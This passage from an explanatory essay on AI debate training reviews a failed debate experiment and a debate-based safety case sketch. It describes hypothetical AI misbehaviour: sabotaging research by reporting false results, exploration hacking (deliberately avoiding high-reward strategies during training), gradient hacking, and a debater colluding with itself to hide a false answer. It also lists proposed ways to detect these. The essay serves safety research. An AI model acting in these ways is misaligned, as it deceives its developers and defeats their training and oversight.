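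Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. The estimator's score still fluctuated, and the prover's average reward stayed near zero. Training the 8-billion version for 120 iterations took four days and 200 GB of GPU memory. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the prover's first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and its next subclaim had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it had access to the passage.

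Guan and Hou conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can find. They say the failure isn't just a matter of scale, but they also list small models and limited computing power among the likely causes. They tested only three models, each with at most 8 billion weights, so their results can't show whether scale alone explains the failure.

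The paper's results look more like training that had almost no effect than training that led to a bad equilibrium. The abstract describes agents that "converge to degenerate strategies", but if the prover barely changed, it didn't converge to anything. The paper also doesn't report how often the trained prover answered questions correctly, which is what the theorem is about.

### The estimator had the wrong goal

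The estimator's training also differed from the game in the theorem, where Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. Guan and Hou instead trained Bob to be accurate about subclaims in general, reasoning that an estimator is supposed to be truthful.

An estimator that knew every answer would do well by both measures, but a limited one may have to choose. Suppose a debate has ten subclaims, and Alice knows all the answers (own example):

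| | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Alice's gain at the human check |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is certain and right about nine, certain and wrong about one | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Bob gives the correct answer 60% on all ten | 0.16 | 0.4 |

The first estimator has the better Brier score but loses more than twice as much, because Alice takes the debate to the one subclaim it gets wrong. The Brier score weights all ten subclaims equally. It also scores each probability separately, so it doesn't penalise Bob for contradicting what he said in the previous round, as the debate's rules do.

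The prover's reward also encouraged both arguments that led to correct final answers and subclaims on which the estimator was wrong, whereas the theorem's rules never use the correct answer to the main question. Because the game wasn't zero-sum, Bob's mistakes didn't translate directly into gains for Alice, and the bound on wrong answers doesn't apply, however small the debaters' slack was.

Guan and Hou also describe soundness as meaning that a dishonest prover has a negative expected reward. The July 2026 theorem instead caps that reward at a small positive amount. Under those rules, a prover can always avoid losses by saying "about right" in every round, so a prover whose average reward stays negative would be far from its optimum (own reasoning).

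Most of the theorem's other conditions also failed or remained unchecked:

- **Provability.** A prover that can't produce relevant subclaims is unlikely to have a strategy that answers them all correctly.
- **Stability.** Nobody measured ρ. Guan and Hou count drifting subclaims as a failure of stability, but the more basic problem is that the answers to irrelevant subclaims don't determine the answer to the main claim.
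- **The estimator.** A 1-billion-weight model may not be able to represent the estimator that the theorem requires, and this one had no access to Alice's strategy.
- **The judge.** The models acting as judge gave noisy verdicts, and the resulting rewards were only weakly related to correctness.
- **Equilibrium.** Neither debater showed steady improvement, so there is no reason to think that they were near their best strategies.

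The experiment is therefore not a counterexample to the theorem, and Guan and Hou don't present it as one. It does show that updating the estimator five times as often doesn't produce a best response if the updates achieve nothing. The experiment didn't test obfuscated arguments directly, since the debates were short and none of the questions had deliberately hidden flaws.

The suggested next attempt would fix one problem at a time. Researchers would start with subclaims that a program can check and train the estimator on its own until its probabilities are reliable. They would then train the prover against a frozen estimator, and finally train both together, with many estimator updates per prover update. This would make a failure easier to explain. But the last stage should reward the estimator for lowering the prover's payoff, or the game would still differ from the one in the theorem.

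### A safety case that depends on equilibrium

A developer who wants to rely on debate needs the equilibrium to hold in practice. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper's example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results.

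The first of their four main claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game. The others are that the agent rarely makes mistakes at such an equilibrium, that it won't get much worse during use, and that the remaining mistakes can't cause a disaster. If the first claim fails, the accuracy theorem can't support the second.

They divide the first claim into three parts and propose evidence for each:

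| What the developer must show | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|
| Debaters of realistic size can play an approximate global equilibrium | A mathematical proof |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Further training brings little extra reward, and the outputs look reasonable |
| The local equilibrium is also an approximate global one | Evidence that training could find the global equilibrium, and that the models haven't left better strategies untried |

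The soundness theorem helps with the first part by showing that the estimator doesn't need vastly more computing power than the prover. The second part is fairly easy to check, and almost all the difficulty is in the third.

As evidence that training could find the equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues point out that computers can solve leader-follower games quickly if every strategy fits in a table. They call this evidence weak because a language model's strategies don't fit in a table. They also suspect that debate is harder than most games, because a model may know something from experience without being able to turn it into a step-by-step argument. Training could therefore take a long time to find the honest strategy.

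Training could get stuck before it reaches an equilibrium, and the paper says it has no good evidence against this. Gradient hacking is another possibility, in which a model manipulates its own training by predicting how its behavior will change its weights. The paper assumes that the system in its example isn't capable enough to do that.

### Strategies that the model never tries

The failure they worry about most is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies that would earn a high reward so that training doesn't reinforce those strategies. They admit that ranking it first is "mostly a hunch".

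Reinforcement learning only strengthens behavior that occurs. Suppose a model uses a certain kind of argument in one debate out of a million. Over 100,000 training debates, there is about a 90% chance that the argument never comes up (own calculation). If it doesn't, training can't reinforce it, however high its reward would have been. This can happen by accident, but a model that understood its training could also cause it deliberately.

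The model's reward would then level off despite further training, and its outputs would look reasonable, so the developer would have the evidence proposed for a local equilibrium. A sufficiently careful model could produce this evidence while far from a global equilibrium.

Buhl and colleagues treat the two debaters as a single agent during training. If that agent were trying to hide something, it could give a false answer as the prover and then accept that answer when acting as the estimator (own reasoning).

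Their answer is that developers need exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models aren't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. They don't know how to get robust ones and call this a major gap, but they suggest several starting points:

- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Let a trusted model make many attempts at the same debate and keep the best. If it beats the trained model, the trained model has missed something.
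- Examine the trained model's internal structure for signs that it stopped improving because it didn't explore, or that some extra training data would have an unusually large effect on its reward.
- Build models that hold back on purpose, and test which training methods overcome this.
- Keep training Bob while Alice's strategy stays fixed, and see whether her reward falls.

They regard the last test as evidence about whether Alice was holding back, but it is better evidence about Bob's slack (own reasoning). This test is also the easiest to try, because it needs only more of the same training. But if the new Bob starts from the same model as the old one, it may avoid the same strategies. A trusted model would have no motive to avoid them, though it may be too weak to find what the stronger model is hiding.

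This approach has the advantage that nobody has to define or detect scheming. If the reward is reliable, it is enough to show that the model isn't giving up a substantial amount of it. In debate, though, even a very small loss is substantial. In the running example with ρ = 2 and *d* = 3, 90% accuracy requires each player to be within 0.00125 of its optimum. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, measuring one strategy's average reward with a standard error of half that margin (0.000625) takes about 230,000 debates (own calculation). Such measurements can only compare strategies that somebody has already found.

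Buhl and colleagues rely less on the guarantee by limiting their case to settings where a few mistakes do little harm, and by continuing debate training while the agent is in use. The continued training is meant to stop the agent from getting worse after its initial training, but it can't correct an agent that never tries the better strategy. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch. In the online version of the sketch, UK AISI, the British government institute where they work, adds that it strongly expects exploration guarantees to require new techniques for looking inside models.
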